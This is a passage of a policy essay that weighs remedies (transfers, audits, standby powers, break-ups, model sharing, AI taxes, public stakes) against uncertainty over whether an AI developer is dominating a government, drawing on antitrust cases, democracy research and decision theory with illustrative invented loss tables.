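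Critics of the ruling see it as a clear false alarm. They argue that the court tried to protect cheap flights but weakened the airline that offered them. A combined JetBlue and Spirit might also have competed better with the four airlines that dominate American air travel.

The sequence of events doesn't establish this. Neither Spirit nor JetBlue had made an annual profit since 2019, and engine faults had grounded some of Spirit's aircraft. JetBlue would have borrowed heavily to pay for the merger, so the merged airline might also have gone bankrupt. JetBlue also planned to take seats out of Spirit's planes and retire the brand, so many of the low fares would have disappeared anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Judge Young had allowed the merger.

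The case shows that the effects of a legal error can outlast the error itself. A single trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, and this one left Spirit free to find another buyer. Frontier, another low-cost airline, made an offer in early 2025, but Spirit rejected it. Neither a new ruling nor a new buyer could restore the company as it was in 2022.

### A possible miss: Facebook and Instagram

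In April 2012 Facebook agreed to buy Instagram, a photo-sharing app with 13 employees, for $1 billion. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reviewed the purchase and let it proceed. Eight years later the FTC sued to undo it, arguing that Facebook, now called Meta, had bought a young competitor to protect a monopoly. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC, finding that it had not shown that Meta held a monopoly at that time, because Meta competed with TikTok and YouTube for people's attention.

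The ruling seems to support Easterbrook, since a dominant company met a new competitor without a court's help, but a correction that depends on one foreign competitor is not very reliable. TikTok became a serious challenger in the United States only about six years after the Instagram purchase, and it had the backing of a large Chinese company. It also nearly disappeared after Congress passed a law in 2024 to ban the app unless its owner sold it.

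Judge Boasberg also did not decide whether the FTC was right in 2012. The law required proof of a present violation, so Meta could win even if it had held a monopoly for several years after the purchase. People may have had worse products or less privacy during those years, and the ruling could not undo those losses.

The two cases show how hard it is to identify a mistake even afterwards. They are also weak evidence of how much harm domination does, because neither Spirit's passengers nor Instagram's users lost the power to sue, vote or complain.

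### How often countries recover from lost democracy

Political history offers closer comparisons. The Varieties of Democracy project at the University of Gothenburg uses expert ratings to score countries from 0 to 1 on how free and fair their elections are and on related freedoms such as speech and association. Researchers who use these scores call a substantial, sustained fall an episode of autocratization. An episode begins with a drop of at least 0.01 in a year and counts if the total fall reaches 0.1.

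In *How Democracies Prevail* (2021), Vanessa Boese and colleagues studied what happened to democracies once such a decline had begun. Only about one in five avoided breakdown and remained democracies. The researchers counted 59 episodes of decline and 36 breakdowns since 1993. Democracies with strong judicial checks on the government were more likely to survive. National wealth helped to prevent a decline from starting, but the researchers found no sign that it helped after that.

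*When Autocratization Is Reversed*, by Marina Nord and colleagues, gives more hopeful evidence. It counts 102 "U-turns" between 1900 and 2023, in which a country's democracy score fell and then soon rose again. These made up 52% of all episodes of autocratization, and 73% of those in the last 30 years. In about 90% of the U-turns, the country regained or exceeded its earlier level of democracy.

These findings are compatible, because a country can lose its democracy and recover it a few years later. Nord and colleagues also counted declines in countries that were already autocracies, where a U-turn may restore only limited freedom. For a government weighing the cost of failing to recognize domination, the evidence suggests that democracies often break down once a serious decline has begun, but that the loss is far from certain to be permanent.

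The one-in-ten chance of entrenchment used above could be too low or too high. Nearly half of all episodes did not become U-turns, but some of those countries recovered much later and some recent declines are still in progress. The data also concern governments, usually led by a ruler who wanted more power, and no country has yet had to take back its tax office, police and benefits system from an AI company.

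### Whether those recoveries depended on workers

The historical record may make recovery from domination look easier than it would be once AI replaces workers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that rulers listen to people partly because they need their labour. If so, a country that lost its jobs to AI could at the same time lose its usual way out of domination.

Poland is the clearest example in their favour. Strikes at the Gdańsk shipyard in 1980 led to Solidarity, an independent trade union that soon had about 10 million members. The government imposed martial law in December 1981 and banned the union, but it could not run the economy without the people who had joined. After new strikes in 1988 it agreed to negotiate, and in June 1989 Solidarity won 99 of the 100 seats in the new Senate.

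Wider comparisons suggest the same. *Who Revolts?* (2019), by Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig, compared the social make-up of movements against governments since 1900 and found the clearest link with later democracy where industrial workers dominated. The link may partly reflect where such movements arise, since countries with a large industrial workforce also tend to have cities, schools and newspapers.

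Other countries recovered mainly through their institutions. Brazilian voters removed President Jair Bolsonaro in 2022, and the courts upheld the result. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024. The National Assembly voted it down within hours, before trade unions called for strikes, and the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April.

Even there, people's work mattered in another way. The Constitutional Court attributed the assembly's quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Automated security forces would remove that reluctance, so AI also poses a risk in countries where strikes did not bring down the government.

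No one knows how much this lowers the chance of recovery. The 52% rate of U-turns comes almost entirely from countries whose rulers still needed many workers, clerks and soldiers, so it is probably too high for a country whose rulers do not need them.

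## How can a remedy be chosen while the diagnosis is uncertain?

Ministers who cannot tell relative decline from domination must still decide what to do about the developer, and waiting is one of their options. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers several rules for such cases. All of them require a government to list its possible remedies and the situations it might be in, then estimate how bad each remedy would be in each situation.

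The losses below are invented. Each is a single number that combines everything the government cares about, such as lost output, poverty and people's exposure to unchecked power. Higher numbers are worse.

| Remedy | Loss under relative decline | Loss under domination |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 100 |
| Cash transfers | 0 | 90 |
| Transfers plus checks | 3 | 55 |
| Full package (transfers, checks and a standby power) | 5 | 35 |
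| Forced break-up | 30 | 20 |

Cash transfers to households, funded by a tax on the developer, make up for the unequal incomes of a country in relative decline, but they leave a dominating company in control of the tax office. The checks on the company are disclosure rules, audits and protection for whistleblowers. A *standby power* is a legal power that parliament creates now but the government may use only if a stated condition is met, such as the company defying a court order. Breaking up the company does the most to counter domination, but also the most damage if the diagnosis is wrong.

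Doing nothing is worse than cash transfers in both columns, so we can rule it out. The economist Charles Manski writes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) that decision theorists agree nobody should choose an option if another is at least as good in every situation and better in some. Choosing among the other four remedies is harder.

### Weighing each loss by its probability

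One rule is to choose the remedy with the lowest *expected loss*, which is the sum of its losses in each possible situation, each multiplied by the probability of that situation. At a 25% probability of domination, the expected loss is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 90 = 22.5 for cash transfers and 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 20 = 27.5 for a break-up.

Ministers can also ask how likely domination would have to be before the break-up became the better choice:

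1. If the country is in relative decline, the break-up does 30 more units of harm than transfers. Call this extra loss F, for false alarm.
2. If domination is under way, transfers leave 70 more units of harm than the break-up. Call this extra loss M, for missed domination.
3. If p is the probability of domination, the break-up is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F.

Rearranging the last line gives a threshold for choosing the stronger of any two remedies:

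p > F / (F + M) = 30 / (30 + 70) = 30%

The government should therefore prefer a break-up to cash transfers whenever the probability of domination is above 30%, even if domination is less likely than not. Doubling both F and M would not change this threshold, because it depends only on their ratio.

Comparing every pair in the table the same way gives the best remedy at each probability.

| Probability of domination | Remedy with the lowest expected loss |
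|---|---|
| Below about 8% | Cash transfers |
| About 8% to about 9% | Transfers plus checks |
| About 9% to 62.5% | Full package |
| Above 62.5% | Forced break-up |

Break-up requires a much higher probability of domination when the alternative is the full package than when it is transfers alone. Compared with the full package, break-up does 25 more units of harm under relative decline and 15 fewer under domination, so its expected harm is lower only if the probability of domination exceeds 25/40, or 62.5%.

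If ministers considered only cheques and a break-up, and put the probability of domination at 25%, they would send the cheques, for an expected loss of 22.5. The full package would reduce that loss to 12.5. On these numbers, they gain more from finding a good intermediate remedy than from improving their estimate of the probability, because they would choose the package whether they put the probability at 10% or 60%.

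Competition lawyers call a version of this calculation the error-cost framework. Manne (2020), in *Error Costs in Digital Markets*, says it aims to minimise the expected cost of false positives, false negatives and administration, including the cost of gathering evidence. Like Easterbrook, Manne worries more about false positives than false negatives, especially in innovative markets.

That view amounts to assuming a larger F for the break-up. If the harm from a mistaken break-up were 100 instead of 30, the government would prefer a break-up to the full package only when the probability exceeded about 86%. The thresholds for adding audits and a standby power would stay at 8% and 9%, so the damage done by break-ups is not a reason to reject audits. Audits would become harder to justify only if complying with them cost companies much more than the table assumes.

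### Choosing without a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, that nobody can justify a probability for such events, would rule out expected loss altogether. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule in 1951 that needs no probabilities. It uses *regret*, the loss from a remedy in a given situation minus the loss from the best remedy available in that situation. Under relative decline the best remedy is cash transfers, with a loss of 0. Under domination it is the break-up, with a loss of 20. Subtracting these from each column gives:

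| Remedy | Regret under relative decline | Regret under domination | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Cash transfers | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Transfers plus checks | 3 | 35 | 35 |
| Full package | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Forced break-up | 30 | 0 | 30 |

A government following *minimax regret* chooses the remedy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the full package, with a largest regret of 15. It is not the best remedy in either situation, but it is never more than 15 units worse than the best. Manski recommends the rule for this reason. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025), he calls a policy with a small maximum regret "uniformly near optimal" and considers this desirable for planners who have no credible probabilities.

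People sometimes confuse minimax regret with the *worst-case rule*, under which a government chooses the remedy whose largest possible loss is smallest. By that rule it would choose the break-up, which could bring a loss of up to 30, over the full package, which could bring a loss of up to 35. According to Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic".

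Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, point out that the worst-case rule has a further weakness: a disaster that no decision can affect may determine the choice. Suppose the future with relative decline also included a war abroad that cost the country 100 units whatever ministers did about the developer. The worst outcome would then be a loss of 100 from cash transfers, 105 from the package and 130 from the break-up, so a government following the rule would switch from the break-up to cash transfers. The regrets would stay the same, since the war would add 100 to the loss from every remedy, including the best one.

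Anderson and Zachary see why public planners like minimax regret. Planners' decisions can determine whether individual companies succeed or fail, and a fixed procedure without disputed probabilities protects planners from suspicion of favouritism. Britain's National Grid has used the rule, under the name "least worst regret", to choose each year which electricity network projects to start. Anderson and Zachary also compared minimax regret with the worst-case rule on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios. The average cost was about 0.329 with minimax regret and 0.343 with the worst-case rule, about 4% higher.

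Another possibility, from Manski's work, is to apply different remedies in different places. Imagine a country of 100 similar regions, each with its own AI supplier, whose government can choose only between cash transfers and break-ups. Let F = 30 be the regret in a region where a break-up was a mistake, and M = 70 the regret in a region that got only cash transfers when domination was under way. The government minimises its maximum regret by breaking up the suppliers in M/(F + M), or 70%, of the regions. If the country is in relative decline, the 70 mistaken break-ups produce an average regret of 0.7 × 30 = 21. If domination is under way, the 30 regions that got only cash transfers produce an average regret of 0.3 × 70 = 21. Any other share would make one of these two averages higher.

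The mixture is better than either remedy applied everywhere, but worse than the full package. It doesn't help against a single national developer, and it treats similar companies differently. Manski answers the same complaint about medical treatment by noting that everyone has the same chance of receiving each treatment beforehand. A supplier that lost its business in a lottery would probably not accept that answer, and a court might not either.

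### The precautionary principle

Many people would say that when the possible harm is as grave as domination, the government should take precautions before the diagnosis is certain. Environmental law has a precautionary principle, which comes in milder and stronger versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 holds that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration, issued by a meeting of environmentalists in 1998, goes further by calling for precautionary measures even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

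The Rio version rules out the argument that parliament should wait for proof of domination by the developer before paying for audits. It does not settle whether ministers should stop at audits or add a standby power. Under the Wingspread version, the developer would have to prove that it is not gaining unchecked power over officials. It probably couldn't, because the absence of complaints could also mean that people are afraid to complain.

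The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the best-known objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He argues that the strong version of the principle gives governments no direction at all, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. A break-up might destroy useful products or put a dangerous model into more hands, and a minister proposing one could not prove it safe either. Even a standby power might pass to a bad government. If anyone whose proposal might do serious harm must first prove it safe, nobody in the table can do so.

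Sunstein attributes the precautionary principle's appeal to how people think about risk. They feel losses more than missed gains, worry about dangers that come easily to mind, and often consider how bad an outcome would be without asking how likely it is, which he calls "probability neglect". He also notes that self-interested groups can exploit the principle, as European farmers did to keep out American competitors who used genetically modified crops. An AI developer's rivals could do the same by describing its success as a threat to liberty.

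Sunstein accepts that a low risk can justify regulation and that paying to prevent a small chance of disaster makes sense. But he complains that people apply the precautionary principle to one risk and ignore the others.

Ioannis Lianos, in *Synthetic futures and competition law*, defends precaution for AI markets in particular. He argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works poorly when nobody knows the probabilities, small changes can feed on themselves, and a market may tip irreversibly towards one company. Critics have accused competition authorities of intervening in digital markets only after they had tipped. He allows that precaution can mean accepting more false positives in order to have fewer false negatives, and proposes matching its strength to the state of knowledge:

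- If there is no advance evidence about what harm might follow, and the harm would be impossible or very costly to contain, the response may be as strong as a ban.
- If the possible harms are known but not their likelihood, authorities should set rules for whole classes of conduct, reverse the burden of proof, and adjust their remedies step by step as they learn.
- If both the harms and their likelihood are known, authorities can judge case by case, perhaps with a higher standard of evidence.

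Lianos replies to Sunstein that regulators can weigh one risk against another and count the benefits they give up as a possible harm of regulating. This answers the objection that precaution leads to paralysis, but regulators who weigh the risks on both sides again need numbers for F and M, and must use expected loss, minimax regret or a similar rule. Precaution then determines who has to produce the evidence and rules out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, while another rule determines the remedy. Lianos also limits his article to harm to competition and sets aside harm to democracy, which he thinks may call for precaution as well. In the country with dependent officials, the harm to democracy is larger than the harm to competition.

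### What better evidence is worth

Ministers could pay for more evidence before choosing a remedy. The evidence is worth the amount by which it lowers their expected loss, which is zero if it could not change their choice. Manne's framework includes the cost of obtaining information among the costs to minimise, which implies that ministers should buy evidence only if it costs less than it is worth.

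Take the signal from the earlier example, a senior regulator who joins the company soon after ruling in its favour. It appears in 60% of countries where domination is emerging and 20% of the others, and the government starts with a 10% probability of domination. Without looking for the signal, it would choose the full package, with an expected loss of 8. If it looks:

1. The signal appears 24% of the time and raises the probability to 25%. The package is still best, with an expected loss of 12.5.
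2. The signal is absent 76% of the time, and the probability falls to about 5%. Cash transfers are now best, with an expected loss of about 4.7.
3. The average is 0.24 × 12.5 + 0.76 × 4.7, or about 6.6.

Looking for the signal is therefore worth about 1.4 units. Perfect knowledge would be worth 6 units, because ministers would send cheques in nine cases out of ten and break up the company in the tenth, for an average loss of 2.

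Checking for the signal helps ministers only when it doesn't appear and they can safely do less, because if it does appear they choose the same package they would have chosen without checking.

If a dominating company can hide the signal half the time, the evidence is worth almost nothing. The probability of domination rises only to about 14% when the signal appears and falls only to about 9% when it doesn't. Ministers choose the full package in the first case and transfers plus checks in the second, but these remedies have nearly the same expected loss at those probabilities. The average expected loss is 7.96, just 0.04 lower than without the evidence. A law requiring regulators to disclose their later jobs would raise the value of the same search from 0.04 to 1.4.

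The signal's value also depends on the observer's starting probability. An observer who starts at 1% sends cheques and one who starts at 30% chooses the package, whether or not they see the signal, so the signal has no value to either. With these losses, it affects the choice only for observers who start between about 3% and 17%, or between about 36% and 77%.

A government that follows minimax regret would use the signal differently. It can decide in advance, for example, to break up the company if the signal appears and introduce the package otherwise. Under relative decline the signal wrongly appears 20% of the time, so the plan's average regret is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. Under domination the signal fails to appear 40% of the time, so the average regret is 0.4 × 15 = 6. The plan's maximum average regret is therefore 10, compared with 15 for introducing the package regardless of the signal,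 and no other fixed plan does as well.

So this government would break up a company because one regulator changed jobs. Someone who initially put the probability of domination at 10% would raise it only to 25% after that news, and at 25% the break-up has more than twice the expected loss of the package. Ministers with no starting probability cannot account for how rare domination might be, which is a serious drawback of the rule in a country with good reason to think domination unlikely.

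### Whose numbers go in the table

The choice of remedy depends on the estimated loss of 35 units for the full package under domination, which assumes officials would use the standby power against a company they fear. If they never dared to, the package would do no better under domination than transfers plus checks, with a loss of 55. A government that puts the probability of domination at 10% would then choose transfers plus checks. One following minimax regret would choose the break-up, because every milder remedy would have a regret of at least 35.

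A different error would change the choice under only one of the rules. Suppose the package's loss under relative decline were 15 units instead of 5, perhaps because audits delayed useful products. A government at 10% would drop the standby power, since the package's expected loss would be 17, against 8.2 for transfers plus checks. A government following minimax regret would keep it. The package's largest regret would still be 15, so the extra loss would have no weight in the decision.

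Such errors do not always matter much. At 10%, the original package is better than transfers plus checks by only 0.2 units, and the order would reverse if its loss under domination were 38 instead of 35. Ministers who got that comparison slightly wrong would lose very little.

Anderson and Zachary describe a way to choose when people can agree only on a range of probabilities. The government calculates each remedy's highest expected loss within the range and chooses the remedy where it is lowest. If advisers agree that domination is between 5% and 40% likely, the highest expected loss is 36 for cash transfers, 29.5 for the break-up, 23.8 for transfers plus checks and 17 for the full package, so the government chooses the full package. If they had agreed on a single figure instead, the choice would have changed only if that figure were below about 9%.

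The losses also reflect moral judgements that no economist can make on the public's behalf. Manski cites Paul Samuelson's view that economists may work out the consequences of value judgements without sharing them, but adds that in practice they often choose a scale partly by guessing at society's values and partly for convenience. He also quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on laboratory tests of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. A standard of proof that produces too many false positives will cause overregulation, and one that produces too many false negatives will cause underregulation, so even a technical choice involves a view about which mistake is worse.

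Pettit and his critics disagree about whether unused power does harm. Someone who thinks it does no harm might halve every loss in the table's domination column, which would raise the threshold for adding checks to transfers from about 8% to about 15%. At a 10% probability of domination, a follower of Pettit would choose both transfers and checks, while a critic would choose transfers alone, even though they agreed on all the evidence.

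Those who supply the numbers may have an interest in the result. The developer may exaggerate the harm of audits, and an agency that hopes to hold the standby power may play down its drawbacks. Parliament could reduce the problem by publishing the estimated losses before any company is under suspicion. It would also have to decide which situations to include. Manski notes that decision theory deals only with the possibilities someone has listed. A table with two columns leaves out, for example, the case where a remedy hands the company's power to ministers.

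### Options that nobody intends to choose

Minimax regret has a defect that expected loss doesn't, because adding an option can change the choice among the others. Suppose an official adds seizing the company to the list, with an invented loss of 80 under relative decline and 0 under domination. The official would not choose this, since its largest regret is 80. But it lowers the best loss under domination from 20 to 0, which raises the package's largest regret from 15 to 35. The break-up's largest regret stays at 30, so the official now chooses the break-up instead of the package.

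The developer's allies can use the same trick. They could propose subsidising the company, claiming a gain of 80 under relative decline and admitting a loss of 110 under domination. If this plan replaced the seizure on the original list, every other remedy would look bad under relative decline next to the supposed gain. Cash transfers would then have the smallest maximum regret, 80, compared with 85 for the package and 90 for the subsidy.

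Anderson and Zachary prove that this can be done for any option that is the sole best one in some situation. They also show that minimax regret can produce circular preferences. In one of their examples, a planner offered only two options at a time prefers y to x, z to y, and x to z. They warn that companies bidding for public projects could game the process.

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. In *Econometrics For Decision Making*, Manski replies that it is not a sound reason to dismiss the rule. His view is understandable, because if seizing the company really would end domination completely, the package falls further short of what is achievable than ministers had thought, and it is not absurd to take that into account. The reply is less convincing when someone adds an option in bad faith.

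*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) sets out a weaker independence condition that offers a partial safeguard. Under this condition, adding an option cannot change the choice among the existing ones if, in every situation, at least one existing option is still among the best. This is why adding "do nothing" to the table is harmless. A government that uses minimax regret therefore needs to examine only the options that set the benchmark in at least one situation, and to exclude any that it could not lawfully carry out or whose numbers no independent body would support.

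### When one loss is enormous

Advocates of a break-up may say that a loss of 100 is far too low for living under unchecked power, perhaps for generations. The table shows the effect of multiplying every loss in the domination column.

| Losses under domination multiplied by | Probability above which a break-up has a lower expected loss than the package | Choice under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
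| 1 | 62.5% | Full package |
| 10 | about 14% | Break-up |
| 100 | about 1.6% | Break-up |
| 1,000 | about 0.2% | Break-up |

With a large enough multiplier, a government would break up a company even if it was almost certain there was no domination. Minimax regret, which doesn't use probabilities, doesn't prevent this. A government using it switches to the break-up once the multiplier passes two, however unlikely domination is, whereas one that uses expected loss and puts the probability of domination at 10% switches only once the multiplier passes 15. Anderson and Zachary show that expected loss has the same problem for a planner who is extremely averse to risk, because the worst scenario then determines the choice, however small its probability.

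A mistaken break-up might also leave ministers with unchecked power of their own, so someone could multiply its loss by 1,000 too. The threshold then goes back up to about 67%, and the answer depends on the ratio of two enormous numbers that nobody has measured.

Smaller multipliers are easier to defend. In the earlier entrenchment example, a one-in-ten chance that domination lasts 100 years instead of ten raised its expected duration from ten years to 19. If harm grows in proportion to time, the multiplier is 1.9, and minimax regret and expected loss both still lead to the full package. If the chance of entrenchment is one in five, the multiplier is 2.8. A government using minimax regret would then break up the company, while one using expected loss would do so only if the probability of domination were at least about 37%.

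## Which remedies fail when the diagnosis is wrong?

The loss table was based on the assumptions that cash transfers do little against domination and that a break-up does a lot of harm when there is no domination. How well these assumptions hold depends on details such as who can stop a payment and what a court orders a company to hand over.

### Cash that someone can stop

In the country with working courts, cash transfers do what ministers want. A tax on the developer pays for them, households recover some of the share of national income they lost, and nobody gains power over anyone else. The transfers probably wouldn't do much economic damage either. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reviews the evidence on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Trials have generally found that people work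 about as much as before and feel better off, although no country has made such a scheme permanent.

In the country with dependent officials, the same payment goes out through a benefits agency that runs on the developer's systems. A family can survive a few missed payments if they make up a tenth of its income, but not if they make up half, so a more generous transfer gives whoever controls the system a stronger threat. If the developer held up a town's money until the mayor dropped a complaint, the mayor would give in sooner the more residents relied on it. The small benefit that the loss table lists for transfers under domination may therefore be too high.

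### The republican case for a basic income

Transfers can also protect people from domination, which is why some republican philosophers support a basic income. In *A Republican Right to Basic Income?* (2007), Pettit argues that workers with nothing to fall back on are exposed to an employer's whims. If they could live on a payment from the state, they could quit, and the employer would know it. Lovett also favours an unconditional payment, partly because a means test gives officials discretion over the people they assess.

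The argument works only if the payment is large enough to live on and the payer cannot easily withdraw it. Otherwise the worker comes to depend on an official instead of an employer. The argument is also somewhat weaker if AI replaces most workers, because people without jobs have no employer to escape. The payer then holds the remaining power, so the legal status of the payment matters more than its size.

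American law offers examples of strong and weak protection. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that New York could not cut off a family's welfare payments without first giving the family a hearing. Claimants can enforce this right against the payer, and the payments continue during the dispute. Ten years earlier, in *Flemming v. Nestor*, the Court had let the government stop the old-age benefits of Ephram Nestor, whom it had deported for past membership in the Communist Party. The Court held that paying into the system for years had not given Nestor a property right to the benefits.

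Alaska pays every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund, and many Alaskans think of it as theirs by right. But in 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year, ruling that dividends, like other spending, need the legislature's approval. The payment was $3,284 a person in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

A transfer is therefore safer under domination if a formula in law sets the amount, complaints go to a court or tribunal that the payer neither appoints nor funds, and payments continue until it rules. The agency would also need a way to pay people without the developer's software. In the country with working courts, these safeguards would require little change, since claimants can already sue. In the country with dependent officials, parliament would have to create them before the tribunal's members had the same reasons as everyone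 else to fear the company.

### Breaking up a company that dominates nobody

A break-up is meant to give ministers and customers an alternative to the developer, but people in the country with working courts already have alternatives. The break-up would harm them mainly through the loss of scale. A leading model is expensive to train but cheap to serve to one more customer. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and has 100 million customers, so the training cost is $100 per customer. If a court split the developer into four equal companies and each trained its own model of the same quality, the cost would rise to $400 per customer. More likely, the four companies would train cheaper and weaker models.

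The break-up would also weaken some safety controls. One security team now guards the developer's strongest model, but afterward four companies might each hold a copy. A decision to withhold the model's hacking abilities, like those Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2026, would then protect the public only if all four followed it. Any of them might relax the restriction to win customers from the others.

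Break-ups can also fail under domination, where ministers need them most. When the American government broke up the telephone company AT&T in 1984, it created seven regional companies, and each kept a monopoly on local calls in its own area. If a court gave one successor the tax office and another the police, each agency would still depend on a single supplier. The break-up would help only if several successors could run the same system and officials could switch between them. Ministers would also need an agency willing to enforce the order against a company its staff feared. The invented loss of 20 for a break-up under domination applies only if such an agency exists.

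### Compulsory access to strong models

A government could require the developer to share its strongest model instead of breaking the company up. If the problem is relative decline, this would let smaller companies, universities and hospitals build on that model, and narrow the gap between the leader and everyone else.

Spreading copies of a model more widely raises the risk of misuse. A government can limit this risk by having the developer give copies only to organisations it has vetted, but each new holder is another place the model could be stolen from. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 1% chance of losing its copy in a given year, independently of the others. With ten holders, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, and with 50 it is about 39%. While the total chance is small, it rises almost in proportion to the number of holders.

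The developer could keep the model on its own computers and let others use it over the internet on equal terms. This is much safer, since the developer can watch for misuse and block dangerous customers. Under relative decline, it may be the better choice for a dangerous model if a regulator makes sure the terms are equal.

If the problem is domination, giving people access only through the developer's own service doesn't solve it. A developer that can block a criminal can also block a newspaper, and it can see what its rivals and government ministries ask the model to do. People escape that power only if someone else holds a working copy and has the chips to run it, so the form of sharing that best prevents misuse protects least against domination. A trustee could hold a copy on behalf of the tax office and release it only if the developer cut off service. That would add one holder instead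 of 50.

The best historical evidence suggests that sharing a technology does little to weaken a company's hold over its own market. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents for free, while keeping its telephone monopoly. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found that other companies then produced many more inventions building on those patents outside telecommunications, but found no effect inside the industry, where AT&T still decided whose equipment to buy. Forcing a company to share its AI model might likewise help inventors, except those trying to sell to the government offices it already supplies.

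### Taxing AI use or sharing ownership

Transfers need funding, and some taxes on AI would work better than others. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a surcharge on the use of AI models, which process text in small units called tokens. At a rate of 10%, a developer that sold consumers $1 million of model use would owe $100,000. Under the proposal, AI sales between businesses would be exempt, and cloud companies would count the tokens and report them to the tax office.

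Growiec and colleagues think such a tax would lose its effect. Their survey, dated September 2026, compares policies in a simple model of the economy. Output, Y, depends on physical capital, K, which includes chips and robots, and on cognitive work, S, which people or AI can do. Physical capital and cognitive work complement each other, so having more of one is of limited use without more of the other. Their example equation is

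Y = (αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ)^(1/θ), with θ < 0.

α is the weight on physical capital. Because θ is negative, an input that becomes more plentiful relative to the other earns a smaller share of income. Suppose α = 0.5, θ = −1, and K and S both start at 100. Output is 100, and each input earns half of it. If better software then raises S to 900 while K stays at 100, output rises to 180, but physical capital now earns 90% of it and cognitive work only 10%.

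In this model, as long as people are needed for some essential tasks, their work stays scarce and well paid, and inequality eventually falls back towards its old level. If AI can do everything, wages and payments for AI software both shrink towards zero as shares of income, and nearly all income goes to the owners of chips, robots and other physical capital. The comparison below covers this second case.

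| Policy | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax, paid out as basic income | Unchanged | Unchanged in the long run |
| Consumption tax, paid out as basic income | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on capital or computing, paid out as basic income | Unchanged | Lower |
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Lower |

A token tax reduces inequality at first, perhaps by more than a tax on capital, because fewer people own AI companies than own capital in general. But it falls on a shrinking part of the economy, while a tax on capital falls on the growing part. Suppose all income comes from capital, and the government takes half of it and pays everyone the same amount. Someone who received ten times the average income now gets half of that plus half the average, or 5.5 times the average, and someone who owned nothing gets half the average. The gap has fallen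 from ten times the average to five.

Universal basic capital gives everyone an equal claim on income from capital. Growiec and colleagues say people must not be able to sell these claims, or a few buyers could concentrate ownership again. Payments would grow automatically with the capital stock, whereas a basic income would keep pace only if parliament tied it to capital income.

The survey makes no numerical predictions, and one of its assumptions is hard to reconcile with its conclusion. In its example, payments for AI software dwindle because software grows faster than the machines that run it. But Growiec and colleagues also write that cognitive work and physical capital would grow at the same rate in the long run. In their example equation, equal growth would hold income shares steady, and a token tax would keep raising money. The case for taxing or sharing physical capital is still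 stronger than the case for a token tax, because it doesn't depend on which assumption is right.

### Equal incomes under unequal control

Growiec and colleagues point out that a 100% tax on income from capital, shared equally, would lead to the same incomes as giving everyone an equal share of the capital. With the tax, however, a small group would still own all the chips and robots, and could decide which ministries got computing power first and which newspapers got none.

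The invented countries would look identical in a model of income, because it has no variable for whether anyone enforces a court order. Growiec and colleagues leave monopoly power unspecified and assume that people stay in control of AI. They also treat the tax rate as something the government simply sets, but in the country with dependent officials, the developer would influence it. They do expect owners of capital to evade tax and to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their profits, but this is speculation and isn't part of their equations.

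Even universal basic capital, as they define it, is only a right to income. Everyone could have an equal claim on the developer's profits and still have no vote on what the developer does.

Irwin and colleagues worry more about power and, like Kulveit and colleagues, compare a state that lives on AI taxes with an oil state that can neglect its citizens. They claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. An accurate description of Saudi Arabia would better support their worry about power, since the state has paid for much of its citizens' comfort for decades and they cannot vote it out.

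Irwin and colleagues' own tax has the same weakness. It would make the state depend on AI companies' sales, and the first check on the tax would depend on a cloud company counting tokens honestly. If one company is both the cloud provider and the developer, they would apply the same rules to it. An outside auditor could catch false figures in the country with working courts, but in the country with dependent officials the company would in effect decide how much tax it owes.

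### Shares with and without a say

In 2026 several people proposed giving the public a stake in AI companies. A stake could include *income rights* (claims to money from an asset), *control rights* (a say in how the asset is used), or both. An ordinary share carries some of each, but lawyers can separate them.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Its seven founders control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters but no claim on profits, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* A trust holds another special share, also without a claim on profits, that lets it choose most of the board. People who bought ordinary shares own an economic stake, but together they have 49.9% of the votes on general matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

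The American government's stake in the chipmaker Intel shows how little control a large shareholding can bring. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, report that officials demanded about 10% of the company in 2025 in connection with an earlier grant. Wilkins and Tucker value the stake at five times what the government paid. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat and would vote with the board on most questions. Taxpayers have done well financially but have gained almost no power over Intel. Wilkins and Tucker want public ownership to give people a say in how AI companies change work and public debate, and a stake with the same terms as the Intel deal would not do that.

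### OpenAI's reported 5%

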